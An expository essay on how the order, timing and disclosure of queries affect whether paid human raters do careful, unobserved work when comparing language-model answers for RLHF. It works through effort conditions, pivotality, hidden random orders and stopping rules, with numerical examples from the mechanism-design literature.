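# Getting human raters to do unobserved work through the order and timing of queries

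## Why a rater may guess, and what a principal can change

Companies that train language models pay raters to read a question and two long answers from the models, then decide which answer is better. Careful checking takes many minutes, because an invented citation or a bug rarely shows on a first reading, while guessing takes seconds. Either way, the company receives the rater's choice and cannot tell from it whether the rater checked anything.

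Anyone who asks others for judgements has this problem, whether an editor with referees or a board with consultants. It belongs to mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to set the rules of a procedure when the participants have their own interests and know things that the rule-setter does not. The rules here cover whom to ask, in what order, with what information and when to stop. The *principal* is the party that asks the questions, sets the rules and uses the answers. A *rater* is a person whom the principal asks for a judgement and who privately chooses whether to work on it. *Effort* is work that burdens the rater, makes the rater's answer more accurate and cannot be seen by the principal. Economists call this hidden effort, and they call the problem it creates moral hazard.

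How much query order can help depends on what the rater wants:

- A juror may care about the decision itself. Order matters to her because it changes the chance that her answer settles the case.
- A consultant may want the principal to choose him for the next contract. Order changes whom he competes with, and whether the principal gets as far as him at all.
- A crowd worker may care only about the payment. Order does nothing for her effort unless her pay depends on something that the order affects.

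Most theorems about query order concern people like the juror or the consultant. Many paid raters are probably more like the crowd worker, so a result that holds for a committee may fail on a rating platform.

### What the work is and where it goes

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes one such job. The chip maker NVIDIA gathered over 40,000 comparisons from more than 6,400 people, and three to five of them judged each pair independently. Raters chose among six degrees of preference, or marked both answers invalid, and wrote a justification of 10 to 50 words. They could use a search engine to check facts, but not a language model. The conversation and two answers together averaged some 6,000 characters, about a thousand words, so reading alone would take several minutes. For *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on professional tasks, specialists compared finished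 pieces of work from their own occupations and took over an hour per comparison on average.

The comparisons usually train a reward model, a program that gives any answer a numerical score. The standard way to fit it, which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, set out, is the Bradley–Terry model. If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the model puts the chance that a person prefers the first at

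exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

The developer picks the scoring function, or reward model, that best fits the recorded choices, then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons.

Guesses shrink the fitted score gap between answers. Suppose 80% of careful raters would prefer the first answer. Fitting the formula to their choices gives a gap of about 1.39. If 40% of the labels are instead coin flips, the first answer wins only 68% of the time, and the fitted gap drops to about 0.75. The better answer still scores higher, but the company has paid full price for a training signal little more than half as strong.

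Human raters now compete with cheaper sources of feedback, such as the automatic checks that can verify answers in mathematics and much of programming. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, note that many realistic language tasks have no reliable automatic check, and see a growing reliance on human feedback there. A program cannot verify whether a story is engaging, to use Wang and colleagues' example. For such work, *JudgmentBench* (2026) identifies pairwise preferences and rubrics (written lists of criteria for grading an answer) as the two dominant forms of supervision.

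AI raters can also supply preferences, for much less money. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, spent equal sums on human and synthetic comparisons and trained three small open models on each. They put the human comparisons at about $1.30 each and the synthetic ones at one to two cents. At every budget up to $1,000, the synthetic data did at least as well. With $13,000 of human data, two of the three models beat their best synthetic result on helpfulness, but none did on summarization. An AI judge scored the results, which may favor data labelled by another AI, although the judge agreed with two of the authors roughly as often as they agreed with each other. One human dataset also did much worse than another, and standard cleaning did not eliminate the difference. Careless rating is one of several possible explanations.

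Developers still buy human judgements. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes human feedback as still central to the later stages of training, alongside synthetic data that developers generate from written specifications of how a model should behave. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports using crowd workers for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), adds that people also write prompts and work on tasks at the edge of what models can do. He says the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

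### Hidden effort and the effort condition

Liu and colleagues model the rater as choosing whether to be careful on each item. A careful rater's label follows the population's true preference, and a careless rater's label is a coin flip. They do not assume bad intent, since tiredness or missing expertise also produces labels that are close to random. They cite noise above 20% in many preference datasets, a figure that combines all these causes.

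Careless preference rating is hard to catch. Often no true label exists, because reasonable people prefer different answers. The quality of the trained model is a late and noisy measure of any one rater's work, because it depends on thousands of labels from many people. Even if a principal knew the right answer, a single reply would reveal little, since a rater who works and is right 80% of the time still makes errors, and a guesser is right half the time.

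*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), treats the supervision of models by fallible people as a mechanism design problem. Raters cannot help most of the flaws it lists, such as limited attention, cognitive bias and moral blind spots. But they do choose how much hidden effort to make, so the rules can change it.

Getting a rater to do the work and getting her to report truthfully what she found are separate problems. Under a flat fee per item, a rater has no financial incentive to lie about what she found, but she also has none to examine the answers. A rater with a private motive, such as wanting to steer the model, may instead study both answers closely and then report whatever serves that motive.

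The *effort condition* is the inequality that must hold for a rater to prefer working and reporting truthfully to guessing. When the rater stands to gain a single prize, it reads:

(chance of the prize after work and a truthful report − chance of the prize after a guess) × value of the prize ≥ cost of the work.

The prize is a right decision for a juror, the next contract for a consultant, and a bonus for a crowd worker. Under a flat fee, raters are as likely to be paid for guessing as for working, so the pay gives them no reason to work, whatever the order of the queries. Some people on flat fees still work hard. Conscience makes the effort feel less burdensome, and fear of losing the job works like a payment that depends on the answers, provided that somebody checks them.

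The principal also partly controls how much a rater loses by working carefully. In October 2026, bianet's *Humans in the machine* described a contractor on a project for a leading AI lab. Soon after she started, the client cut the time allowed per task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over. Under those terms, a careful rater risks working unpaid and can avoid that risk by guessing.

Her case also bears on *commitment*, an assumption behind nearly all the theory. Commitment means that the principal fixes the rules in advance and keeps to them after seeing the answers. Raters choose their effort based on the rules they expect, so a promise the principal may break gives them less reason to work. The other standard notion is *equilibrium*, a set of choices, one for each rater, in which no rater would do better by changing only their own.

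### Three raters asked at once

Most of the arithmetic can be done with one small example. A principal must decide which of two answers is better, and beforehand each is equally likely to be. She asks three raters and goes with the majority. A rater who works picks the better answer with probability 0.8, at a cost of $0.50. A rater who does not work flips a coin. The raters err independently, so the example leaves out cases where one misleading cue fools several of them. The principal uses *simultaneous querying*, meaning that she asks all three without using any answer to decide whom to ask next.

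If all three raters work, the majority is right with probability 0.896, the sum of the probabilities that all three are right (0.8³ = 0.512) and that exactly two are (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384).

If two of the three raters work, the third rater's answer changes the decision only when those two disagree. She is then *pivotal*. They disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. When they do, the decision is right 80% of the time if she works and 50% if she guesses, a difference of 0.3. So her work raises the chance of a right decision by 0.32 × 0.3 = 0.096.

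Suppose the rater cares about the decision and values a correct one at V dollars. She will make the effort if 0.096 × V ≥ 0.50, so V must be at least about $5.21. If the principal asked only her, she would always be pivotal, and a V of $1.67 would be enough.

In between, two raters may work while the third guesses. Suppose each rater values a right decision at $4. If the other two work, a rater's own work is worth 0.096 × $4, or about $0.38, to her, so she guesses. Each of the other two then faces one worker and one guesser, who disagree half the time. Working therefore raises the chance of a right decision by 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, which is worth $0.60, so both keep working. In this equilibrium the majority is right with probability 0.80, the same as a single working rater.

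At $3, even the larger gain of 0.15 is worth only $0.45, so nobody works and the majority is no more accurate than a coin flip. If the principal had asked only one of the three people, the gain from working would have been worth $0.90, so that person would have worked and been right 80% of the time.

Larger groups weaken the reason to work very quickly:

| Raters asked at once | Majority accuracy if all work | Chance that the others split evenly | Gain in accuracy from one rater's work | Value of a right decision needed for all to work |
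|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | (no others) | 0.300 | $1.67 |
| 3 | 0.896 | 0.320 | 0.096 | $5.21 |
| 5 | 0.942 | 0.154 | 0.046 | $10.85 |
| 7 | 0.967 | 0.082 | 0.025 | $20.35 |
| 11 | 0.988 | 0.026 | 0.008 | $63.07 |

An exact tie among the other raters is less likely when there are more of them. It is also less likely when they are accurate, because people who are usually right usually agree. Ten other raters split evenly about 25% of the time if they all flip coins, but less than 3% of the time if they all work. A rater who trusts her colleagues therefore has less reason to check.

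The $0.50 covers about two minutes of work at $15 an hour and is far too low for specialists. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, which relayed a Bloomberg report in October 2026, says recruiters were advertising that rate for civil rights attorneys and up to $120 an hour for software engineers. At those rates, an hour-long comparison would cost hundreds of times as much as the one in the example. The effort condition depends only on the ratio of cost to stakes, so every threshold in the table rises in proportion to the cost.

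Even $1.67 looks optimistic for a paid rater. Her label is one of tens of thousands used to train a reward model, so settling a single comparison hardly changes what the model learns. If she has no other interest in the outcome, V is close to zero and no group is small enough.

### Where majority voting goes wrong

In *Eliciting Informed Preferences*, Camara, Immorlica and Lucier (2025) analyse committees whose members must spend money or effort to learn their own preferences. They identify three ways majority rule fails in this setting, of which the most familiar is shrinking pivotality.

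Another reason a rater may guess is that her work benefits everyone, but she weighs only her own share of the benefit against the cost. In the example with V at $4, suppose the principal values a right decision at $10. The third rater's work would then be worth 0.096 × ($4 + $4 + $4 + $10), or about $2.11, to the three raters and the principal together. She still skips it, because it costs her $0.50 and her own share is $0.38.

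A rater who does the work may still misreport what she finds. If she cares about the outcome, she should assume her vote decides it, since her vote matters in no other case, and that assumption tells her something about what the others saw. In the three-rater example this does no harm, because her vote decides only when the others split, and their answers then cancel, so she should follow her own evidence. Under a unanimity rule, it can lead her to hide a fault. Suppose the principal accepts a model's answer only if all three raters approve it, good and bad answers are equally likely, and a rater who works has found a fault. Her vote counts only if both others approved. Two approvals favour a good answer by 16 to 1 and her own finding favours a bad one by 4 to 1, so the odds are 4 to 1 that the answer is good. If she trusts the others to report what they saw, she should approve the answer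 and not report the fault. Camara and colleagues point out that majority rule can cause the same kind of distortion when voters have only partial information, and that more elaborate schemes such as quadratic voting, where people buy extra votes at rising prices, share these problems.

Very little of this applies to a rater who cares only about pay. She doesn't care how the vote turns out, so the chance of deciding it gives her no reason to distort her report or to do the work. Camara and colleagues' own remedy adds money to the vote, but it assumes a planner who can commit to any rules and spend without limit, which few buyers of training data can do.

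### What the principal can change

The principal cannot observe effort, but she controls most of what enters the effort condition.

- **How many to ask at once.** Instead of asking everyone together she can use *sequential querying*, asking raters in turn and letting each answer decide whether and whom to ask next.
- **What to disclose.** A rater who knows that two earlier answers agree can work out that hers will not matter. With a *hidden position* she does not learn how many raters came before her or what they said.
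- **When to stop.** A *stopping rule*, fixed in advance, says when the principal ceases to ask and decides. It also affects what a rater can infer from the fact that someone is asking her at all.
- **Whom to ask first.** This matters when raters differ in accuracy, in cost or in what they want.
- **How to pay.** The principal can mix in *known-answer items*, questions whose right answer she already has, and pay by the results on those. She can also use *agreement pay*, which depends on whether a rater's answer matches other raters' answers. For someone who wants only the money, the other choices on this list affect effort only if they change what she can expect to earn by working.

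## Choosing between asking everyone at once and asking in turn

In the three-rater example, the third rater's work matters only when the other two disagree, and she cannot know whether they do when all three are asked at once. If the principal instead asks two raters first and asks the third only if they disagree, the third knows that her answer will decide the case, so she has as much reason to work as a lone rater would. The first two have no more reason to work than before if they know they are going first, so much depends on how burdensome they find the work.

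Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2006), in *Overcoming free riding in multi-party computations*, work out when asking in turn helps a group whose members share a goal but would each rather leave the work to the others. Their results depend on information taking effort to get. As they point out, Dekel and Piccione showed in 2000 that when it takes no effort, asking in turn can achieve nothing that asking everyone at once cannot.

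### A joint decision without payments

Each agent in their model has a private bit, 0 or 1, which he can choose to learn. The bits are independent, and each equals 1 with the same probability q ≥ 1/2. Every agent wants the principal to compute some function of all the bits correctly, such as which value is in the majority. Agent j gets a benefit v if the result is right and nothing if it is wrong, and learning his bit reduces his payoff by c. Nobody pays him, and the principal receives his reported bit but cannot see whether he looked it up.

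The theorems cover *anonymous* functions, whose value depends on how many bits equal 1 and not on whose they are. Majority is anonymous, and so is consensus (whether all the bits agree). A procedure for asking the agents has two parts:

- The *order function* takes the answers so far and picks the agent whom the principal asks next.
- The *information function* takes the answers so far and fixes what the principal tells that agent about them. She might disclose everything, nothing, or only that the result is still open.

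Simultaneous querying is the special case in which no agent hears anything. Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz call a procedure *appropriate* if it has an equilibrium in which the result is right for every possible set of bits. That equilibrium must be free of errors, but there may also be worse ones. For example, if everyone else in a majority vote reports 1 without looking, one agent's answer can't change the result, so it is also an equilibrium for everyone to report 1 without looking.

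An agent who guesses will name the likelier value and be right with probability q. A wrong guess hurts him only if he is pivotal. His effort condition is therefore

(chance that he is pivotal, given what he knows) × (1 − q) × v ≥ c.

The principal's choice of order and information affects only the chance of being pivotal.

### The hiring committee

Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz's main example is an economics department with a job candidate who has written 11 papers. Each of 11 committee members gets one paper to read. Each paper is equally likely to be good or bad, and the department wants to make an offer if most of them are good. A right decision is worth $1,000 to each member, and reading a paper takes time worth $400 to him.

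Suppose the department asks all eleven members at once and ten of them read. The eleventh is pivotal only if the other ten reports split five to five, which has probability 252/1,024, or about 0.246 (Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz round this to 0.25). If he guesses, he gets the full $1,000 when he is not pivotal and $500 on average when he is, so he expects 0.75 × $1,000 + 0.25 × $500 = $875. If he reads, he gets at most $1,000 − $400 = $600, so he guesses. The other ten members reason the same way.

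If everyone read, each member would have $600, compared with $500 if the department decided by guesswork. But under the effort condition, members will read only if reading costs each of them no more than 0.246 × 0.5 × $1,000, or about $123.

Majority rule is vulnerable to this because most single votes do not change the result. The size of the committee is not enough to cause it. If the 11 agents instead wanted to know whether the number of 1s was odd or even, changing any bit would change the result. Every agent would then always be pivotal, and a cost of 0.4 of the stake would be below the limit of 0.5.

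Simultaneous querying works less well when one value is much more likely than the other. With five agents and majority rule, it supports costs up to 0.19 of the stake when the two values are equally likely, so it works at a cost of one eighth. When one value has probability 0.8, ties among the other agents are rarer and a guess is right more often, so the limit falls to 0.03 and a cost of one eighth is too high. A rater who checks for faults that seldom occur is in much the same position.

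### Asking the cheap agents first

Their second example shows how the order of queries can matter. Four agents want to know whether their bits are all the same. Each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and each agent values a correct result at 1. Three of them can look up their bits at no cost, but the fourth has a cost of 0.4.

If the principal asks all four at once, the fourth agent is pivotal only when the other three agree, which happens a quarter of the time. He expects 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875 if he guesses and gets 0.6 if he looks, so he guesses.

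Now the principal asks the three free agents first. Three quarters of the time they disagree, so there is no consensus and she doesn't need the fourth agent. Otherwise she tells him that the result is still open. He is certain to be pivotal, so guessing is worth 0.5 and looking is worth 0.6, and he looks. The result is always right, and he has to look only a quarter of the time.

The principal did not have to tell him what the others had reported. More generally, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz prove that if any appropriate procedure exists for an anonymous function, there is one in which the principal truthfully tells each agent only whether the result is already settled.

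The proof simplifies an arbitrary procedure step by step. Agents know the rules, so an agent who hears a message can work out which earlier answers would have led the principal to send it, and she may as well tell him that set of answers directly. If some answers in the set settle the result and others leave it open, the principal can split the message in two and tell the agent which is the case. An agent who hears that the result is settled will guess, which does no harm. An agent who hears that it is open is more likely to be pivotal than under the original message, so if that message was enough to make him work, this one is too. Finally, the principal can merge all the "still open" messages into one, leaving out anything else they disclosed. The agent was willing to work after each of them, so he is still willing to work when he doesn't know which one he would have received.

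For three agents, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz count 12 × 2²⁷ possible procedures, about 1.6 billion. With the theorem, the designer has to check only the 12 possible orders.

A principal who must fix the order in advance can ask agents from the lowest cost to the highest, because that order works whenever any fixed order does. An agent can be pivotal only while the result is open, and the longer it stays open, the more likely the next agent is to be pivotal. If a higher-cost agent comes before a lower-cost one and both are willing to work, both will still be willing after they swap places. The lower-cost agent now has the chance of being pivotal that was enough for the higher-cost agent, and the higher-cost agent has a better chance than before.

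A committee of five shows the effect. Let each member have one paper, equally likely to be good or bad, with majority rule and $1,000 at stake for each as before. Their reading costs are $100, $180, $180, $200 and $400. If the department asks everyone at once, it supports costs only up to $187.50, so the last two members guess. If it asks in order of cost and tells each member only that the result is open, all five will read when asked:

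| Position | Member's cost | Chance that the result is still open | Chance of being pivotal if it is | Highest cost that supports reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | 1.00 | 0.375 | $187.50 |
| 2 | $180 | 1.00 | 0.375 | $187.50 |
| 3 | $180 | 1.00 | 0.375 | $187.50 |
| 4 | $200 | 0.75 | 0.500 | $250.00 |
| 5 | $400 | 0.375 | 1.000 | $500.00 |

The order has to change if members hear each other's reports. When the first two papers both turn out good, the third member knows that he matters only if the last two are both bad. His chance of being pivotal drops to 0.25, so he will do the work only if it costs him $125 or less, and a $180 member would guess. The department should therefore start with the two $180 members and put the $100 member third. The $200 and $400 members can still go last, because the department reaches them only when the vote is close.

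Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2012), in *Sequential Information Elicitation in Multi-Agent Systems*, turn this into a general rule for public answers. At each step, the principal asks the agent who finds the work most burdensome among those who would still be willing to do it. This saves the agents who find it less burdensome for when a single answer is unlikely to matter. If any appropriate procedure exists under public answers, the rule produces one. They also give a fast algorithm that checks whether one exists, and the principal can then work out whom to ask as the answers come in, without planning for every possible sequence.

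With private messages, a principal can sometimes do even better by letting the answers affect the order. The consensus function is again an example, this time with three agents whose costs are 0, 0.26 and 0.30 of the stake. In any fixed order that starts with the zero-cost agent, the second agent is pivotal half the time and so will work only if its cost is at most 0.25 of the stake. Neither of the other two agents will therefore work if asked second.

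Now the free agent's bit decides who is asked next, the 0.26 agent if it is 0 and the 0.30 agent if it is 1. If the 0.30 agent hears that the result is open, he could be second (probability 1/2) or last after two matching answers (probability 1/4), so he puts the odds at two to one that he is second. His chance of being pivotal is 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1 = 2/3, which is enough to make him work at a cost of up to 0.33. The same calculation applies to the 0.26 agent, so both work. Because neither knows his position, the possibility of being last, when he is certain to be pivotal, offsets the possibility of being second, when his chance is only 1/2.

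### Why equal costs remove the advantage

All these examples rely on asking someone with a low cost first. In the hiring committee, though, everyone's cost is $400. Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz prove that when costs are equal, an appropriate procedure exists only if asking everyone at once is already appropriate.

The reason is that their order function is deterministic. It picks a particular agent to go first, and because he knows the rules, he knows he is first. He has learned nothing about the other bits, so he is as likely to be pivotal as under simultaneous querying. If that chance is enough to make him work, it is enough for everyone else with the same cost, and the principal can ask them all at once. If it isn't, he guesses and the procedure fails at its first step. In the hiring committee, the first member compares $875 with $600, just as he did before.

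A principal who randomizes the order and keeps it secret can avoid this problem. Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2012) state, without a worked example, that a random order can succeed where every deterministic one fails, even with equal costs. The 2006 paper illustrates this with the three-agent consensus case, minus the free agent, and a coin toss to decide who goes first. The example does not quite show this, because with only two agents each is always pivotal for consensus, so any order works.

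Hiding a random order does work when the rule requires both agents to say yes. Suppose working costs each of two reviewers 0.30 of the stake, each is equally likely to find a yes or a no, and the principal asks the second only if the first says yes. A reviewer who knows he is first is pivotal half the time, which justifies a cost of at most 0.25, so he guesses. If a coin flip decides the order and neither reviewer learns the result, a reviewer who is asked has a 2/3 chance of being first and a 1/3 chance of being second. His chance of being pivotal is also 2/3, which justifies a cost of up to 0.33, so both reviewers work.

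### A random hidden order in the hiring committee

The same device helps the 11-member committee only slightly. The department asks members in random order, without telling them their positions, and stops as soon as six papers have come out the same way. If everyone reads when asked, the department asks 9.29 members on average, and in nearly half of all cases it has to ask ten or eleven.

The department therefore asks a given member with probability 9.29/11, or 0.845. If he is pivotal, the other ten papers split five to five, so the vote cannot have closed before his turn and the department always asks him. His chance of being pivotal once asked is then 0.246/0.845 = 0.291.

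| | Everyone at once | Random hidden order |
|---|---|---|
| Members asked, on average | 11 | 9.29 |
| Chance of being pivotal once asked | 0.246 | 0.291 |
| Highest cost that supports reading | $123 | $146 |
| Value of a right decision needed at a cost of $400 | $3,251 | $2,746 |

The calculation uses the 2006 definitions, except that the order is chosen at random. The effort condition is the same, and the result is still correct for every set of papers. If reading costs $130, for example, a random hidden order gets the whole committee to read, while no deterministic procedure does.

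At $400, no choice of order and information will work. The papers are independent and evenly balanced, so under any order at least 9.29 members on average must read before the result is settled. Some member must then read with probability at least 0.845. He is pivotal with probability 0.246 overall, so in at least one situation he must be expected to read when his chance of being pivotal is at most 0.291. Above $146, therefore, no procedure without payments can always get the majority right.

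Relaxing that standard does not help much here either. If the department asks one member and follows his paper, he is always decisive, but one paper in 11 predicts the majority poorly. The decision is right 62% of the time if he reads and 50% if he guesses, so his reading is again worth about $123 to him.

### Groups and unequal roles

Asking people one at a time is slow. Bahar and Tennenholtz (2005), in *Sequential-Simultaneous Information Elicitation in Multi-Agent Systems*, let the principal ask some agents together and others in turn. They find that when the bits are evenly balanced, or when the function is majority or another threshold function, the principal can fix the order in advance instead of choosing each group based on earlier answers. They also give efficient algorithms for checking whether a suitable procedure exists and for building it.

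In the five-member committee, the department could ask the three cheapest members together, then the $200 member if those three disagree, and the $400 member only if the vote is tied two to two. That takes at most three rounds instead of five. It also works when reports are public, because the first three answer before hearing each other.

Anonymity is also a restriction, since some raters' answers deserve more weight than others'. *Information elicitation and sequential mechanisms* (Aricha and Smorodinsky, 2013) drops the symmetric function and the assumption that the bits are independent and identically distributed. In its example, geologists study the oil reserves in a tract of land, and any of them may fabricate a study to avoid the cost of doing one. The oil company can hire them one after another and show later geologists some of the earlier results. Aricha and Smorodinsky prove that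 communication can make honest work possible where it otherwise wouldn't be, and that a simple form of communication is again enough. But the example still assumes that the geologists and the company all want an accurate forecast.

### Noisy judgements

Two differences between the committee and raters affect the arithmetic. Each committee member holds a separate piece of the answer and learns it exactly if he reads his paper. Raters who compare two model answers all try to judge the same thing, and each can be wrong.

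The pivotal chances in the committee are therefore much too high for a large panel of good raters, who tend to agree. Small panels look better than they do in the committee, because a single careful rater is right 80% of the time, whereas a single paper is a poor guide to the other ten.

Early answers also become evidence about later ones, unlike in the committee example, where a member learns nothing about the fourth paper from the quality of the first three. If two careful raters have both chosen answer A, then A is better with probability 16/17, or 94%. A third rater who hears this can copy them and be right more often than if she had worked and reported only what she found. Public answers therefore weaken her reason to work in two ways, since they can show her that her answer is unlikely to matter and can also improve her guess.

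The standard of success also has to change, because no number of noisy answers makes a decision certainly right, and so no procedure can be appropriate in Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz's sense. A decision can be settled only in the sense that the remaining votes cannot reverse the majority, and a principal may well want to stop earlier if further answers add little. Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz leave noisy information about a common truth for later work, but the benefit of a hidden order does not depend on exact information. Shen (2025), in *Sequential Solicitation of Costly Information*, studies advisers who have noisy signals and want to be hired, and finds that a hidden order can get them to acquire information at higher costs than simultaneous querying can.

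### Raters with no stake in the result

For a rater who cares only about pay, v is zero, so making her pivotal gives her no more reason to do the work. Under a flat fee per answer, asking in turn only saves the principal money. In the committee, it would cut the average number of fees from 11 to 9.29, or by about 15%.

Pay can replace the missing stake if it depends on the decision being right. Ronen and Wahrmann (2005), in *Prediction Games*, study agents who are indifferent to the result and a principal who pays them after she learns the truth. The smallest reward for a right result that makes an agent work is

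cost of effort ÷ ((1 − q) × chance that he is pivotal, given that the principal asks him).

This is the committee's effort condition solved for the value of a right decision, with a bonus replacing the member's own interest. The order of queries now affects how much the principal must pay. Ronen and Wahrmann show that, for anonymous functions, the principal pays the least for an exact result by asking agents in random order, telling each one only that their answer is needed, and stopping once the result is settled.

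Asking in turn can save a lot of money. In their example, a product will be ready on time only if all five managers involved have good news about their own part. Each has good news with probability 1/2, and finding out costs a manager $1,000 of her time. If the company asks all five at once, each is pivotal with probability 1/16, so the company must promise each of them $32,000, a total of $160,000 for $5,000 of work. If it asks them one at a time in a random hidden order, it stops at the first piece of bad news and asks 1.94 managers on average. The formula then gives a reward of $12,400 for each manager asked, for an expected bill of about $24,000.

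Asking in turn saves less with majority votes, because the outcome stays undecided for longer. If the hiring committee consisted of paid readers with no interest in the candidate, asking everyone at once would cost 11 × $3,251, or about $35,800. Asking in a random hidden order would cost about $25,500, which is 29% less but still almost seven times the value of the readers' time.

The reward is so high because it usually does not depend on the reader's own work. If the department could check each report directly, it could pay a reader $800 for a correct one. Guessing would earn him $400 on average, and reading would also earn him $400, after subtracting his $400 cost. His chance of being pivotal, and therefore his place in the order, would no longer matter.

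Ronen and Wahrmann's scheme also depends on an event that later reveals the right result, such as whether the product ships on time. A company that buys preference labels usually has no such event, so it cannot pay the bonus that would make a hidden order useful to a rater who cares only about money.

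## Deciding what to tell a rater and when to stop asking

A principal who buys noisy judgements has to decide how sure to be before it stops asking, and what to tell each rater in the meantime. Gershkov and Szentes (2009), in *Optimal voting schemes with costly information acquisition*, solve this problem for a group that must choose between options without knowing which is best, and whose members all want the same thing. Each member can do unobserved work to get a signal, a piece of evidence that may be wrong, and no money changes hands. The aim is to make the group as well off as possible on average.

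Gershkov and Szentes prove that no scheme does better than a sequential one that works like this:

1. The principal commits to a stopping rule.
2. She picks one member at random from those she has not yet asked.
3. She asks that member to get a signal and report it, without disclosing how many people she asked before or what they said.
4. She combines the report with the earlier ones, then either decides or goes back to step 2.

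If a member expects the others to do the work and report truthfully, he does best to do the same.

A random hidden order raised the highest workable cost by only 18% in the 11-member hiring committee, but it helps a small panel of noisy raters more.

### Why silence helps

Any scheme in which the principal tells raters something about what has happened so far can be changed so that she tells them nothing, while the order of queries, the stopping rule and the decisions stay the same.

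A rater who hears messages will guess after any message that makes the work look pointless, so to keep her working, the work must seem worth the effort after every message. If she hears nothing, she can't tell apart the situations that the messages would have revealed. The work then only has to be worth the effort on average, with each situation weighted by how likely she is to be in it. A rater who would work after every message will therefore also work if told nothing, and one who would guess after some messages may work too. Telling her nothing also makes guessing less attractive, because she can no longer base her guess on what she has heard.

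Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2023) use the same argument in *Sequential Mechanisms for Evidence Acquisition*. The earliest version they know of is in a 1986 paper by Myerson.

In the three-rater example, the principal asks two raters, stops if their answers match, and otherwise asks the third. The first two match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so she asks 2 + 0.32 = 2.32 raters on average. A third answer could not reverse a 2–0 vote, so she reaches the same decision as if she had asked all three, and it is right with the same probability of 0.896.

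What a rater's work adds depends on her position:

| What the rater knows | Chance that the principal asks her | Gain in accuracy from her work | Value of a right decision needed for her to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is first | 1.00 | 0.096 | $5.21 |
| She is second | 1.00 | 0.096 | $5.21 |
| She is third | 0.32 | 0.300 | $1.67 |
| Nothing | 0.77 | 0.124 | $4.03 |

The last row is the average of the other three, weighted by how often the principal gets that far: (0.096 + 0.096 + 0.32 × 0.3) / 2.32 = 0.288 / 2.32 = 0.124. A rater who is told nothing has a 14% chance of being third, when her answer decides the case. That chance makes her average gain 29% higher than if the principal asked everyone at once.

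Suppose each rater values a right decision at $4.50. If the principal hides the raters' positions, working is worth $0.56 to each rater and costs her $0.50, so all three work when asked. If the principal tells them their positions, working is worth only $0.43 to each of the first two if the other works, so they won't both work. One works and the other guesses, and the decision is right 80% of the time. The third rater would work in either case, so telling her that she is third doesn't help the principal.

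Telling the second rater what the first one chose does not help either. If she copies that choice without looking, the principal stops with a decision that is right 80% of the time, compared with 89.6% if she works, so her gain from working is again 0.096.

The averaging argument holds whatever raters want and whichever position gives them the most reason to work. Ben-Porath and colleagues study people who all want the same thing from the principal, such as university departments competing for one job slot, and who can prove their merits with some effort. Suppose the university asks one of two departments first and gives it the slot if its case is better than the median. Otherwise, the university asks the second department too and picks the stronger case. A department that knows it is first wins 62.5% of the time, and one that is asked and knows it is second wins 75% of the time. If the order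 is random and hidden, a department that is asked wins two thirds of the time, so it will prepare a case if the effort is worth up to two thirds of the slot's value. If the departments knew the order, the first would prepare a case only if the effort was worth up to 62.5% of that value.

The reverse holds for the consultants in Shen's model, who want to be hired. A consultant who learns that he is the last one asked knows that the principal is still undecided and will accept whatever he recommends, so he has no reason to investigate. The remedy is again to hide the consultants' positions, here so that the last one doesn't learn that he is last.

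Hiding raters' positions in the order of queries doesn't motivate them to do the work if they are paid a flat fee. If the principal could pay a bonus for a correct decision, as in Ronen and Wahrmann's scheme, she would have to offer each rater $5.21 when asking all three at once, but only $4.03 when hiding their positions. Her expected bill would fall from $14.00 to about $8.25.

### How sure to be before stopping

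Gershkov and Szentes find the best scheme among those that always choose the option the evidence favors. In this scheme, the principal stops asking for reports once she is sure enough of one option, and she requires less certainty after each additional report.

The three-rater scheme already has this form. The principal stops after two matching answers, when she is 94% sure, or after a 2–1 vote, when she is only 80% sure.

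If raters were in unlimited supply and could be relied on to work, there would be no reason to accept a smaller lead after asking more people. When raters are equally accurate and err independently, only the lead matters, so an 11–9 vote is as convincing as a 2–0 vote. With the same lead, one more answer is as useful after twenty answers as after two, and it costs the same.

One reason to lower the requirement is that a principal who is running out of raters has to accept less. The other is that a lower requirement encourages effort. In a vote that ends 11–9, twenty people have done the work and most of their answers have cancelled out. A rater who thinks she may be in such a sequence has little reason to do the work herself.

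The effect is easy to calculate. Let the principal stop whenever one answer leads by two, but also set a point at which a lead of one is enough. An earlier cut-off point costs some accuracy and gives every rater more reason to work:

| A lead of one is enough after | Raters asked, on average | Accuracy | Gain from work, once asked | Value of a right decision needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 answer | 1.00 | 0.800 | 0.300 | $1.67 |
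| 3 answers | 2.32 | 0.896 | 0.124 | $4.03 |
| 5 answers | 2.74 | 0.927 | 0.091 | $5.49 |
| 7 answers | 2.88 | 0.937 | 0.079 | $6.36 |
| Never | 2.94 | 0.941 | 0.071 | $7.08 |

If the principal always waits for a lead of two, every position has the same gain of 0.071, so hiding positions has no effect. If the principal lowers the required lead later, there is a position where a single answer decides the outcome. Because raters don't know their positions, the chance of being in that one motivates all of them.

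The best rule depends on how much raters care about a right decision. If they value one at $6, the principal can wait until the fifth answer before accepting a lead of one, but not until the seventh. Even the strictest rule in the table requires raters to value a right decision at only $7.08, compared with $10.85 when five raters are asked at once. It is almost as accurate (0.941 against 0.942) and uses an average of 2.94 answers instead of five.

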